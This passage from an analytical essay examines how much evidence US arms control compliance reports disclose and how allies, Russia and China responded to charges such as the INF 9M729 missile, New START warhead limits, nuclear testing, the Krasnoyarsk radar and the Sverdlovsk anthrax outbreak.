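A third state could have learned very little from the label "serious compliance concern" alone, because it could mean five extra warheads or five hundred. The graded sentences almost rule out a large breach, but leave open whether Russia stayed just under the cap or went just over it. A government afraid that Russia was secretly building up its arsenal could learn most of what it wanted to know from those sentences.

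The department also explained why it could detect one kind of breach but not the other. When the treaty was working, Russia admitted inspectors, declared the warheads at each base twice a year, and reported when missiles moved in and out of service. If a submarine's missiles were removed for long maintenance, their warheads no longer counted toward the total, though they would presumably count again when the submarine returned. A country close to the cap could therefore exceed it for a few weeks through ordinary scheduling. Without the declarations, American analysts had no baseline for tracking such changes. The department acknowledged that even full inspections would have left some uncertainty about the exact number.

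The warhead finding is only level 1 on the scale above, because the department gave no estimate of the total and named no missile or base. An outsider cannot check it, yet it is more useful than the level 2 entry on Russia's biological programme, because it puts a limit on how bad things might be. However, its terms for size and likelihood are loose. The department did not define "small", and "may have" could mean a chance of one in twenty or one in two.

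### The testing charges and their critics

The 2020 compliance report made a grave charge against Russia with little evidence and no clear grading. In May 2019, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had said publicly that Russia was "probably" not keeping to its testing moratorium as the United States understood it. The American "zero yield" standard forbids any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. A year later, the department dropped the "probably" and found that Russia had conducted experiments that created nuclear yield and were inconsistent with the standard.

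The department also said that it did not know "how many, if any" such experiments with a self-sustaining reaction Russia had conducted in 2019. This did not quite undo the charge, though the Federation of American Scientists put "if any" in italics as if it did. The finding covered the whole period since 1996, and a government can be sure that something happened during those years without knowing whether it happened in 2019. But the department did not say when it thought the tests had taken place, so readers could easily mistake an old accusation for a new one. A commentary from the European Leadership Network, a think tank, criticized the department for "flirting with" the charge for several years.

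The passage on China was more specific and claimed less. The department described extensive digging at the Lop Nur test site, the use of chambers to contain explosions and possible preparations to operate the site year-round. That is level 2, since outsiders can look for excavation on satellite images. The department concluded only that it had concerns and could not rule out activity inconsistent with China's moratorium. The Federation objected that the evidence was circumstantial, that the details were in the classified annex, and that open-source analysts had seen nothing alarming. Rebecca Hersman, writing for the Washington think tank CSIS when only the summary was out, also found "nothing dispositive" about Lop Nur in public (*Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control*, 2020). But she credited the department with carefully separating its findings from its concerns, and noted that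 other countries had never agreed to the zero-yield standard.

Hersman's reading seems the fairer one in China's case. An outsider could confirm all the Lop Nur evidence and still not know whether China had tested anything, because tunnels and containment chambers also suit experiments too small to start a self-sustaining reaction, and the American standard allows those. The Federation's complaint is harder to answer in Russia's case, because the department made an outright finding and published nothing that outsiders could use to check it.

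Eight years earlier, Spring and Dodge, writing for the Heritage Foundation, had attacked the report from the opposite position. They complained that the 2012 edition contained very few firm conclusions and was about a third as long as the 2005 one. Its omissions, they said, included the same low-yield tests by Russia and China, which a bipartisan commission on nuclear strategy had mentioned in 2009. They also noted that a senior Pentagon official had referred a congressman to the report for more on Russian help to Iran's missile programme, but they found nothing about it there.

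Each critic disagreed with the president of the day. Spring and Dodge thought the Obama administration was too ready to tolerate Russian cheating, and the Federation thought the Trump administration was collecting excuses to leave treaties. Even so, the Heritage complaint identifies a gap in coding published entries, because a charge the department leaves out has no entry to code for disclosure. Spring and Dodge also offered a more innocent explanation for the vagueness, that the United States might not have had enough satellites and sensors to reach firm conclusions. In that case, vague wording was honest and bolder findings would have been worse.

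### Why governments hold evidence back

The usual defence of the annex is that evidence reveals how a government got it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson argue that states often want to expose another state's violations but hesitate for fear of revealing their sources and methods. If a report quotes an intercepted call, the caller learns which line to stop using. If it includes a detail that only a few people knew, one of them can be arrested. A violator that learns which sign exposed it can also hide that sign next time.

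Governments may withhold evidence to protect the agreement as well as their intelligence sources. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicizing violations can weaken the rules by showing everyone how common cheating is and making it look more threatening to other states, which may then see less reason to hold back. They say governments that understand this publicize violations selectively. If they are right, a third state should be more cautious about taking silence as reassurance, since Washington may keep quiet about a breach to preserve others' confidence in the agreement.

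The level 3 entries in the 2025 edition are consistent with the first defence but do not test it much, because the department had nothing to lose by disclosing evidence that the IAEA or North Korean television crews had already collected. The Russian biological entry fits better. Moscow surely assumes that American satellites photograph Sergiyev Posad, so mentioning the renovation gives little away. The public text does not describe what goes on inside the buildings, and that knowledge would have to come from people or intercepts.

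The defence is weaker for older events. The department named Beijing and Lingbao some fifty years after the production it alleges there, which suggests that old secrets can become safe to release. Yet it has not given a date for any Russian nuclear test in a period that goes back to 1996. Some method used in the 1990s may still be in use and need protecting, but it is harder to believe that this is true of every test. Officials can also change their minds about what is too sensitive to release. The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that in February 2026 one official presented what he called declassified details of the alleged Chinese test.

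The need to protect sources also does not explain why so many findings lack a degree of confidence. The department could write "almost certainly" or "probably" beside each of them without naming a satellite or a spy, as the Reagan administration did for several of its charges in 1984. Stating a degree of confidence can also reveal the limits of monitoring. When the department told Congress that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead cap without being noticed, it also told Moscow that a small excess was hard to detect. But Moscow must have known that already, because Russia itself had shut out the inspectors.

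Carnegie and Carson propose giving the secret to an international body that can analyse it, act on it and keep it from wider circulation. According to a PoliSciData summary of their article, member states shared more intelligence when the IAEA became better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Acton reached a similar view in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014), arguing that sharing intelligence is critical to effective verification, though risky both for the agencies that give it and for the inspectorates that receive it. This arrangement would appeal to a third state because somebody other than the accuser would have examined the secret, even though the third state still would not see it.

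New START had no such body. If Washington had better evidence about Russia's warheads than it published in January 2025, it could put that evidence in the annex for Congress or show it privately to allies. Other countries had only the published statement that Russia "may have exceeded" the treaty's warhead limit.

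## How allies judge US findings

In its dispute with Russia over the 9M729 cruise missile, the United States showed its NATO allies evidence that it kept from the public. The allies were not parties to the INF Treaty, but the missile threatened their cities and could not reach most American ones. Even so, they took more than four years to endorse the State Department's July 2014 finding that Russia had violated the treaty.

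### When Washington knew

Russia's early flight tests, which began in 2008, may have looked legal. The INF Treaty let a party test a missile with a range above the treaty's 500-kilometre lower limit from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Dan Coats, then the head of the US intelligence agencies, explained how Russia used this exception in a November 2018 statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Coats said Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could pass as legal by itself, so the violation was clear only to someone who knew that both involved the same missile.

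Coats did not say when American analysts worked this out. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) cites press reports that the United States noticed worrying activity as early as 2008, and that the Obama administration began mentioning it to members of Congress in late 2011. The Dutch government later wrote that Russia's development of the weapon became clear in 2013.

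The State Department reported no INF issues in its four editions from 2010 to 2013, and these dates help to show when it did not know of a problem and when it chose not to report one. In 2010 and 2011, American analysts may have had only fragments. By 2012, if the press reports are right, the administration's suspicion was serious enough to share with legislators, yet the department repeated the same sentence in that year's edition and the next. It may have had good reasons. A premature accusation could have been wrong, like the one about Soviet nuclear tests in 1984, and would have shown Moscow what the United States had detected. But the department could have reported a concern without alleging a violation. Its silence meant that the report suggested to foreign readers that there was no problem when some members of Congress knew of one.

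### What the public learned, edition by edition

*The Daily Beast* reported on the suspected violation in November 2013 and *The New York Times* in January 2014, months before the State Department published its finding. After publishing it, the department released information slowly, as Ford, the Congressional Research Service and Bugos record.

| Edition | New public information about the missile |
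|---|---|
| 2010 to 2013 | None |
| 2014 | Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which the department did not name |
| 2015 and 2016 | The missile met the treaty's definition, which made every missile and launcher of its type illegal |
| 2017 | The kinds of evidence Washington had given Moscow; the missile was neither the R-500 cruise missile nor the RS-26 ballistic missile |
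| 2018 | The name 9M729, which a US official had already made public |
| 2019, full version | Development from about the mid-2000s, testing complete by 2015, several battalions in the field by the end of 2018 |

According to Arms Control Today's *INF Dispute Adds to U.S.-Russia Tensions* (2017), the department wrote in the 2017 edition of its compliance report that it had given Russia the Russian designator of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. The report did not include these details. Foreign readers learned that Washington had specific evidence and that Russia had seen some of it, but they could not examine it themselves. Russia's Foreign Ministry dismissed the material as "odd bits and pieces of signals".

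While the United States did not name the missile that it said violated the INF Treaty, even allies could misidentify it in public. In October 2016, Estonia's foreign minister said that Russia's Iskander missiles broke the treaty because they could fly 700 kilometres. Opposition members of the German parliament cited this in the preface to a list of questions, and noted that the United States had repeatedly said its accusation concerned a different weapon. The German government replied that in its view the treaty did not cover the Iskander. The Bundestag's *Aktueller Stand des Washingtoner Vertragswerks über nukleare Mittelstreckensysteme (INF-Verträge)* (2017) contains both the questions and the reply.

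Christopher Ford, then at the National Security Council, finally named the missile in a speech in Washington on 29 November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Until then, Coats said, Russia had not acknowledged that the missile existed. Afterwards Russia said that it existed but could not fly as far as the treaty's lower range limit. Publishing the name gave away little, since Moscow already had far more detailed information, and it prompted an admission that any foreign ministry could read. The remaining dispute was over how far the missile could fly.

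The next large disclosure, Coats's statement, came a year later. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) described it as the most detailed American account of the violation to date. President Trump had already announced, on 20 October 2018, that the United States would leave the treaty.

### What allies heard and what they said

Allies had a better view than the public, but the content of their briefings is still secret. *FAQ INF Vertrag*, published in February 2019 by the parliamentary group of Germany's governing Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), says that Washington raised its suspicion early within NATO and backed it up credibly. Allies could not follow the INF Treaty's forum for disputes, the Special Verification Commission, which met in November 2016 for the first time since 2003. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had seats as successors to the Soviet Union, but Germany had none, and its government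 told parliament that it could give no information on the results.

In statements between 2014 and 2017, NATO's leaders and the German government left it to the United States to judge whether Russia had broken the INF Treaty. At their 2014 and 2016 summits, NATO's leaders called on Russia to comply fully and verifiably, without saying that it had broken the treaty. In February 2017, the German government told parliament that it was "concerned" about the American assessment and took the accusations seriously, and it wanted Russia to dispel them credibly.

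On 15 December 2017, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, stated that allies had identified a Russian missile system that raised serious concerns. German opposition members asked which allies had identified it. The government replied, in the Bundestag's *Vorwürfe der Nichteinhaltung des INF-Vertrags für nukleare Mittelstreckensysteme* (2018), that the council decides by consensus. It then summarised what the State Department had said in its compliance reports since 2014. It refused to say, even in a classified reply, whether it had findings of its own, partly to protect its cooperation with foreign intelligence services. That could mean much of what Germany knew had come from those services, but the government gave a very similar explanation in 2024, so the wording may be standard.

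The Netherlands went much further on 27 November 2018. In a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2018), the foreign and defence ministers wrote that Russia had developed the 9M729 missile, was introducing it, and had broken the INF Treaty because the missile's range exceeded 500 kilometres. The Moscow Times' *Dutch Ministers Accuse Russia of Developing Cruise Missile Violating INF Treaty* (2018) translated the letter's key words as "The Netherlands can independently confirm".

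Dutch members of parliament asked what "independently" meant. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* of 29 January 2019, ministers answered that they had relied on an analysis of intelligence the Netherlands had obtained itself and intelligence from partners. The Dutch had therefore done their own analysis but had not necessarily collected all the evidence themselves, and the partners may well have included the United States. The ministers also said that the missile was operational and that its range was "substantially" greater than 500 kilometres. They declined to give the exact range, the number of missiles, their locations or the type of intelligence.

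NATO's foreign ministers jointly endorsed the American finding on 4 December 2018, a week after the Dutch letter. Two months later, the CDU/CSU group wrote that the whole alliance shared the American assessment on the basis of intelligence. The German government has since dropped its earlier caution, stating flatly in the Bundestag's *Der INF-Vertrag, die Stationierung von US-Mittelstreckenraketen in Deutschland* (2024) that Russia had broken the treaty. The members asking the questions quoted the government's 2019 explanation that it had examined the facts carefully and critically, in close exchange with the United States and other allies. They asked whether the case rested only on American information, and whether the United States had shown its evidence only to friendly governments. The government referred them to earlier answers. Searches up to December 2026 found no comparable public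 statement by the British government about its own evidence.

The allies seem to have examined American conduct less closely. Russia alleged that launchers at US missile defence sites in Romania and Poland could fire banned cruise missiles. When members of the Dutch parliament asked for a detailed response to Russia's charges, Dutch ministers referred them to a State Department fact sheet and added that NATO's foreign ministers had confirmed American compliance. In 2024, members of the German parliament asked whether their government had checked American assurances about the launchers. The government replied that it had no reason to doubt them. The assurances may be correct, but an outside state gains little from an ally's endorsement if the ally has relied on the accused state's own account.

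### Evidence, intelligence or alliance politics

The timing suggests politics played a part in the allies' change of language. The Dutch letter came 38 days after Trump announced the withdrawal, and NATO's endorsement came a week after the letter. In the same week as the letter, Coats travelled to Brussels to brief NATO defence and intelligence officials on a decision Washington had already taken, according to Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*. The Federation of American Scientists argues that NATO had preferred to keep the treaty and press Russia, and supported the withdrawal only to avoid an open disagreement.

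Stef Blok, the Dutch foreign minister, partly confirmed that politics affected the timing. Two days after the letter, he told a parliamentary committee that the government had disclosed the intelligence because it now had the information and because the treaty was prominent on the political agenda, including at the coming NATO meeting (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een algemeen overleg*, 2019). He declined to say more about the evidence because that would reveal how the intelligence services worked.

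But a wish to please Washington does not explain the Dutch position well. Blok told the same committee that a world with the treaty was better than one without it, and that he wanted to stop the United States from leaving. Yet confirming the violation strengthened the American case for leaving. A government that doubted the evidence and wanted to save the treaty could have gone on expressing concern, as Germany had done. The Dutch may have hoped that a united accusation would frighten Russia into complying, but that plan would have been risky if they thought the accusation might be false.

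The allies had also begun to use stronger language before Trump's announcement. NATO published its "serious concerns" ten months earlier, when the stated US policy was still to preserve the treaty. The allies had probably coordinated that statement with the United States, which had announced a new strategy for dealing with the violation a week before, but they were not yet trying to defend an American withdrawal.

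By then more evidence had appeared, some of it public. Russia had admitted in late 2017 that the missile existed, after years of denying it to the Americans. The Dutch ministers called Russia's explanations inconsistent, though they based their own finding on intelligence. The Congressional Research Service says Russia had evidently deployed the missile in December 2016, with one brigade at the test site and another at a different base. A deployed missile gives other countries' intelligence services more to observe than occasional flight tests do, though no ally has said that this convinced it.

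Most likely, evidence convinced the allies, and the American decision to leave affected when they said so. It is harder to judge how much of that evidence was American. NATO acts by consensus, so its endorsement does not show that each member investigated separately. Some governments may have had their own intelligence, some may have studied American intelligence critically, and others may have trusted Washington. The Dutch statement is better evidence of independent judgment than NATO's joint statement.

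Alliance politics had a clearer effect on the response to the violation. In the Dutch committee debate, Sven Koopmans of the governing VVD called the violation serious but said ending the treaty was the wrong way to respond. Bram van Ojik of the Green Left said everyone agreed Russia was violating the treaty and wanted it to survive. In the same debate, Raymond de Roon of the far-right PVV would not blame Russia for seizing Ukrainian ships until the incident was investigated, but even he said the missile clearly broke the treaty.

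In November 2018, Blok had wanted to keep the United States from leaving the treaty. By January 2019, the Dutch ministers were telling parliament that the Netherlands and all its allies supported the American ultimatum, which gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance before Washington began to withdraw. They could still describe this as a last chance to save the treaty, but the government now backed a timetable for American withdrawal, even though its view of the facts had not changed. This supports the Federation's account of why NATO accepted the withdrawal, but not a suspicion that the allies made up their belief in the violation to suit Washington. The Federation itself thought that Russia had probably been violating the treaty.

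### New START and Open Skies

The allies endorsed the American finding on New START much faster. On 31 January 2023, the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty because it refused inspections and would not reschedule a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission. Three days later, NATO said in a statement that Russia's noncompliance undermined the treaty's viability, according to the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit.

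Allies did not need secret evidence to judge this finding. Russia had told Washington in August 2022 that it was prohibiting inspections, and it had called off the commission's November meeting a day before it was due to begin. Both governments agreed on these facts, though they disagreed about whether Russia was entitled to act as it did. The allies also did not have to weigh an unwelcome American response, since the Biden administration wanted to keep the treaty and a senior official called both breaches easy to fix.

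The department's other worry in that report was harder for outsiders to assess. In September 2022, Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Without inspections, the department could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout the year, although it thought Russia was probably under it at the year's end. It called this a concern rather than a violation. NATO quickly supported the finding on inspections, but that support is not evidence that its members had counted Russian warheads.

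The Open Skies Treaty is the clearest case of allies accepting an American complaint but rejecting the remedy. In its 2017 report, the State Department raised serious concerns about Russia's compliance. Washington announced in May 2020 that it would withdraw from the treaty, and Ford wrote the next month that Russia had violated it "flagrantly and repeatedly". France, Germany and several other European governments responded to the announcement in a joint statement, saying that they shared the American concerns about Russia's conduct, regretted the decision to leave, and would continue to implement the treaty.

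These governments were parties to Open Skies and flew their own missions over Russia. They could encounter Russian restrictions directly, so they did not have to rely on US findings. They could also keep the treaty going after the United States left. Under the INF Treaty, the same governments could neither inspect a Russian missile nor preserve the agreement without the United States, and their disagreement with the American remedy had little practical effect.

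### What a country without briefings had to go on

Coats said that the 9M729 also threatened parts of Asia. For most of the dispute, from July 2014 to November 2017, a government there without access to American briefings had only an accusation about an unnamed missile and a Russian denial, so it could not ask its own experts about the missile's range or question Moscow about a particular model. After the 2017 edition, it could at least have asked Washington or Moscow to share the evidence that Washington had given to Moscow.

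Russia's admission that the missile existed made its earlier denials look unreliable, but a country can lie about a legal weapon. The remaining dispute was over how far the missile could fly. On 26 November 2018, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range the year before. Coats maintained that Russia had flown it well over 500 kilometres in earlier tests. Neither man published flight data that would have let an outsider judge who was right. *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system*, an article by the German broadcaster DW, noted that barely any technical details were available.

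On 23 January 2019, Russia displayed the canister of its 9M729 missile to foreign military attachés and journalists. Officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away and called it a public relations exercise. Attachés from elsewhere could see the canister and hear Russia's explanation that the 9M729 was slightly longer than a permitted missile because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. The United States rightly objected that a stationary canister could not show how far the missile flew, but it did not offer these countries a better test. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the parties had never agreed on a replacement.

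For such a country, the Dutch letter was probably the most useful document in the dispute. It came from a government that had its own intelligence and wanted the treaty to survive, so the finding was inconvenient for it. The letter still contained no data, and a reader who distrusted all NATO members could reasonably have wanted more. But it gave a better reason to believe the charge than the State Department repeating it for another year. The department published its fullest account in the compliance report of 22 August 2019, twenty days after the treaty ended.

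## How Moscow and Beijing answer the reports

By 30 January 1984, a week after President Reagan's first compliance report, the Soviet government had answered with its own list of alleged American violations. Moscow has issued counter-reports ever since. A counter-report is a published reply in which the accused government rejects the finding and lists alleged violations by its accuser.

The two governments had already been trading complaints in private. Buchheim, a former American member of the commission that handled treaty disputes, said in a 1983 article held in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, that the commission spent about equal time on each side's complaints. He said that if Soviet conduct began to dominate, the Soviets would make sure the Americans had something to defend too. If he was right, the number of Soviet complaints depended partly on the number of American ones,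 so it is weak evidence of how well Washington was behaving.

The early public replies were mostly protest. In February 1985, a Soviet spokesman called the charges "unsubstantiated and groundless" and accused Washington of trying to "poison the atmosphere" of coming arms talks (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1985). That December, the official news agency Tass dismissed the next report as an "anti-Soviet song and dance" a day before it was due to reach Congress (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*). Outsiders could not easily refute the claim that the charges were unsubstantiated. Sources familiar with the first report said the published evidence was substantially weaker than what the administration held (Acres, *Soviet violations broader than told*, 1984).

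### The Russian replies since 2010

The Russian Foreign Ministry has continued to reply to the reports. The table shows where the main complaint in each reply falls on the disclosure scale used for the US report. Some complaints have no level because they concern American policies that break no agreement.

| Reply | Answer to the US charges | Main complaint about the United States | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
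| 2010 | Denial, no proof offered | Blocked talks on biological inspections in 2001 | No breach alleged |
| July 2013 | Denial, no proof offered | Military biology near Russia's borders | 1 |
| April 2016 | Denial, with detailed arguments on two agreements | Banned missile launchers in Romania | 2 |
| May 2019 | Denial, with legal arguments on several treaties | 101 launchers and bombers left out of the New START count | 2 |
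| July 2020 | Denial, and Russia not bound by the US testing standard | Refusal to ratify the test ban treaty | No breach alleged |
| April 2021 | Denial, no proof offered | NATO expansion and planned nuclear deployments | No breach alleged |
| April 2023 (probable date) | Denial | Military biology in Ukraine | 1 |

The entries for 2010, 2013, 2020, 2021 and 2023 are based on news reports, which may leave out detail. One search for Russian replies to the 2025 edition found none.

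Russia's denials and demands for evidence have hardly changed. Expatica's *Russia slams US doubts of compliance in arms treaties* quotes the foreign ministry complaining in 2010 that Washington had listed Russia as a violator "without giving any factual proof". In 2013 the ministry said that the US report "as always" gave no evidence for its biological weapons charges, according to Interfax's *Moscow reacts to U.S. State Dept report on arms control*. By 2021 the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, was calling the whole US report "information noise" (Bugos and Masterson, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, 2021).

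The complaint is often a fair criticism of the published text, because the State Department discloses so little about biological weapons and nuclear testing. But the ministry also made it about the 9M729 missile, after Washington said it had given Moscow test coordinates and company names. A third state could not tell from the Russian reply whether Moscow had received no information or had received a good deal and disputed it.

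The counter-accusations are more varied, and many do not allege a violation. Arms Control Today reported that the ministry's 2017 list of 11 areas of concern included the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and failure to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The United States had a legal right to do both. These decisions may have damaged arms control more than some of the breaches in the US report, but they do not show that Washington breaks agreements it belongs to.

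### What the two longest replies disclose

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the MFA of Russia on the US Department of State's report* (2016) appeared three days after that year's US report. It makes the same INF charges that the State Department rejected in its 2019 edition, against American target missiles, armed drones and missile defence launchers. The launcher charge concerns a system at Deveselu in Romania that Russia said could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Arms Control Today pointed out that this type of launcher had never fired a ground-launched cruise missile, and that Washington said the land version differed from the ship version. Romania could ask to see the launchers, but a visit might not show what they could fire after modification.

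Some of the ministry's claims about Russia's own conduct are easier to check than anything in the US entries on biological weapons. The ministry denied concealing military activity near Ukraine, and said that Ukraine, the Netherlands and Turkey had each inspected the area and recorded no activity above the Vienna Document's thresholds. Another country's foreign ministry could ask the Dutch or Turkish government whether that is true. The comment also says that a Russian inspection in Bulgaria found several dozen American tanks, armoured vehicles and howitzers missing from the official briefing, which Bulgaria could confirm or deny.

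The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019) has 11 headings. Its most useful passage concerns New START, which limited each side to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers. The United States said it had met that limit, partly by converting weapons so that they could no longer deliver nuclear warheads. The ministry objected that the United States had excluded 56 submarine missile launchers, 41 B-52H bombers and four training silos from its count. Including all 101 would bring the American total to 901.

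The ministry called the American figure a manipulation. It said Russia could not verify the conversions and so could not confirm that the United States had reached the limit, but it did not say that the converted weapons still carried nuclear warheads. The State Department had made the same kind of statement about Russia's old biological weapons programme. An outsider can do the arithmetic but cannot examine a submarine's missile tubes. The ministry also noted, correctly, that Washington had confirmed Russia's own reductions. On the published record, then, a third state in 2019 had a rival's confirmation of the Russian cuts but not of the American ones.

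Other parts of the 2019 comment are much weaker. The State Department had accused Syria of failing to declare a reactor. The ministry replied that the IAEA had found no diversion of Syria's *declared* nuclear material, which does not answer the charge. It wrote that Russia had long ago dealt with "all questions" about Soviet biological activity, but gave no details. It also predicted that Washington would find new pretexts for delaying the destruction of its chemical weapons, but the United States finished destroying them in 2023.

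A Russian denial can also be narrower than it sounds. When the State Department made its zero-yield charge about Russian nuclear experiments in 2020, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov replied that Russia had taken no steps that deviated from its obligations. In July, according to TASS (2020), the ministry added that Russia did not have to follow any "US standards" on testing. Neither statement addresses whether Russia conducted the experiments. The ministry also called it "counterproductive" to discuss compliance with the United States until it ratified the treaty, which left no obvious way to settle the matter.

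The apparent 2023 reply, from Ambassador Anatoly Antonov, makes few claims that an outsider could test. In TASS's *Russian envoy blames US for destroying almost all arms control agreements*, he compares the State Department to "a broken record" and suggests that only bored congressmen read its report.

### China's reply in 2020

In the 2020 edition, the State Department raised concerns about Lop Nur and accused Beijing of blocking data from monitoring stations that help to detect nuclear explosions. According to Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian replied on 16 April, the day after the summary appeared. Zhao said that China was among the first to sign the test ban treaty and stayed committed to its moratorium. He accused Washington of refusing to seek ratification and of being ready to resume testing, and urged other countries to "stay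 on high alert".

China's reply was shorter than the Russian replies and had a different emphasis. Zhao cited the Pentagon's published nuclear policy, but that policy was not a violation. The answer Kimball quotes does not explain the digging or the explosive containment chambers at Lop Nur.

The best rebuttal came from the organization that runs the monitoring stations. Its spokeswoman said that all the certified Chinese stations had stopped transmitting in 2018, after testing and certification ended, and had resumed in August 2019 once the operators had new contracts. Kimball treats the interruption as a normal part of certification. The State Department did not repeat the charge in its 2021 edition, though the correction may not have been the reason, since a new administration had taken office by then. Even so, a third state could rely on the organization's correction without trusting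 either Washington or Beijing.

One spokesman's answer does not establish a settled Chinese practice. Beijing also states its views in white papers and in documents for United Nations meetings, and a government would need to check those before concluding that China never assesses American compliance in detail.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In two well-known cases the accused eventually confirmed an American charge, so readers can compare its public replies with what officials knew. The first is the radar near Krasnoyarsk, which Moscow said was for tracking objects in space.

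That explanation persuaded some careful outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) called it "fairly credible". The federation's analysts argued that the site was so far inland that the radar would give late rather than early warning, and concluded that it was probably meant to help attack satellites. They rejected the idea that Soviet planners had chosen the site for its railway and to avoid building on permafrost, because the Soviet Union had plenty of experience building in the Arctic.

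Hoffman (2010) writes in *The Glasnost tours* that a secret CIA report of June 1986 correctly concluded that the Soviet radar was there to close a gap in the early warning network, and that its builders had put it in the wrong place to save money and stay near transport. The agency did not release the report until 2000. Earlier release would have undermined both the Soviet explanation and the more alarming American suggestion that the radar was meant to run a nationwide missile defence.

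Soviet officials privately accepted the charge within months of the CIA report. On 24 December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party defence official, analysed a speech by Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, in a note now published by the National Security Archive. Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. The public American accusation had at least led a Soviet official to tell his superiors the truth, though they did not disclose it for almost three years.

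In a memorandum of 21 November 1987, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), senior Soviet officials including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze complained about American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. The treaty barred new early warning radars outside national territory, and Washington argued that it was only modernizing old ones. The officials discussed mothballing both radars and the Soviet one at Krasnoyarsk, with each side dropping its claims. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. The complaint about Thule had some legal basis, but Moscow was also using it to get better terms for correcting its own violation.

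Washington refused the trade. At a review of the treaty in August 1988, it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union levelled the radar (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the station, as big as an Egyptian pyramid, was a violation. The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw Pact* (1989) reported his claim that Mikhail Gorbachev's government had needed four years to establish this. Hoffman doubts the claim because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum, which shows that he knew exactly what the dispute was about, although it does not concede the violation.

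Publication kept the issue alive but did not move Moscow by itself. The refusal to conclude a treaty that Gorbachev wanted probably mattered more, as did his greater openness. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov won permission to take American members of Congress and journalists to the site, where they took over 1,000 photographs. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* suggested another motive for the confession, that it removed an argument for American missile defence.

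### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military biological facility. Washington suspected an accident with biological weapons, which a 1972 convention prohibits. Moscow blamed tainted meat. According to the National Security Archive, Tass published a reply in March 1980 titled "A Germ of Lying", which accused the Americans of stirring up the arms race. In private, Soviet officials called the outbreak an internal public health matter that they had no duty to discuss.

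American officials were less united than the accusation suggested. The Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment* shows that in March 1980 an intelligence committee saw a high probability of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to biological weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production. Foreign governments would have learned more from that disagreement than from Washington's or Moscow's public statements.

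Private pressure worked better here than publicity, though slowly. In October 1989, the same month as the radar speech, Vladimir Pasechnik, a leading Soviet scientist, defected to Britain and described a huge weapons programme. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses internal papers to trace what happened next. In December, Soviet officials decided to keep the cover story about Sverdlovsk. In January, the Foreign Ministry suggested sharing some information with Washington, but it backed down after the defence minister objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said.

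The British and American ambassadors delivered a confidential protest about the Soviet biological weapons programme on 14 May 1990, and a senior Soviet official wrote to Gorbachev about the programme the next day. But in August Shevardnadze, who had told the legislature that Soviet policy was to acknowledge mistakes, told the American secretary of state that "we have no biological weapons". British and American experts first visited the programme's sites in January 1991. Because London and Washington had raised the matter privately, other countries could not benefit from what the two governments had learned.

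The admission came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. According to a reporter's account relayed in a June 1992 letter (National Library of Medicine, 1992), President Boris Yeltsin said on 27 May that the KGB had traced the outbreak to the weapons facility. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), a study in *Science*, found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the facility. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. This independent, level 3 evidence came fifteen years after the outbreak.

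The Soviet government used much the same language to deny true and false charges. Its denials about its underground nuclear tests were true. The Pentagon's claim that it had lasers able to attack satellites was also false, yet in February 1987 party officials refused to let Americans see the test site. Hoffman found that they were embarrassed by how old the equipment was. When American scientists visited in 1989, one called the lasers "a relic". A government that refuses to open a site may therefore be hiding either a violation or just its own weakness.

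### Reading the two reports together

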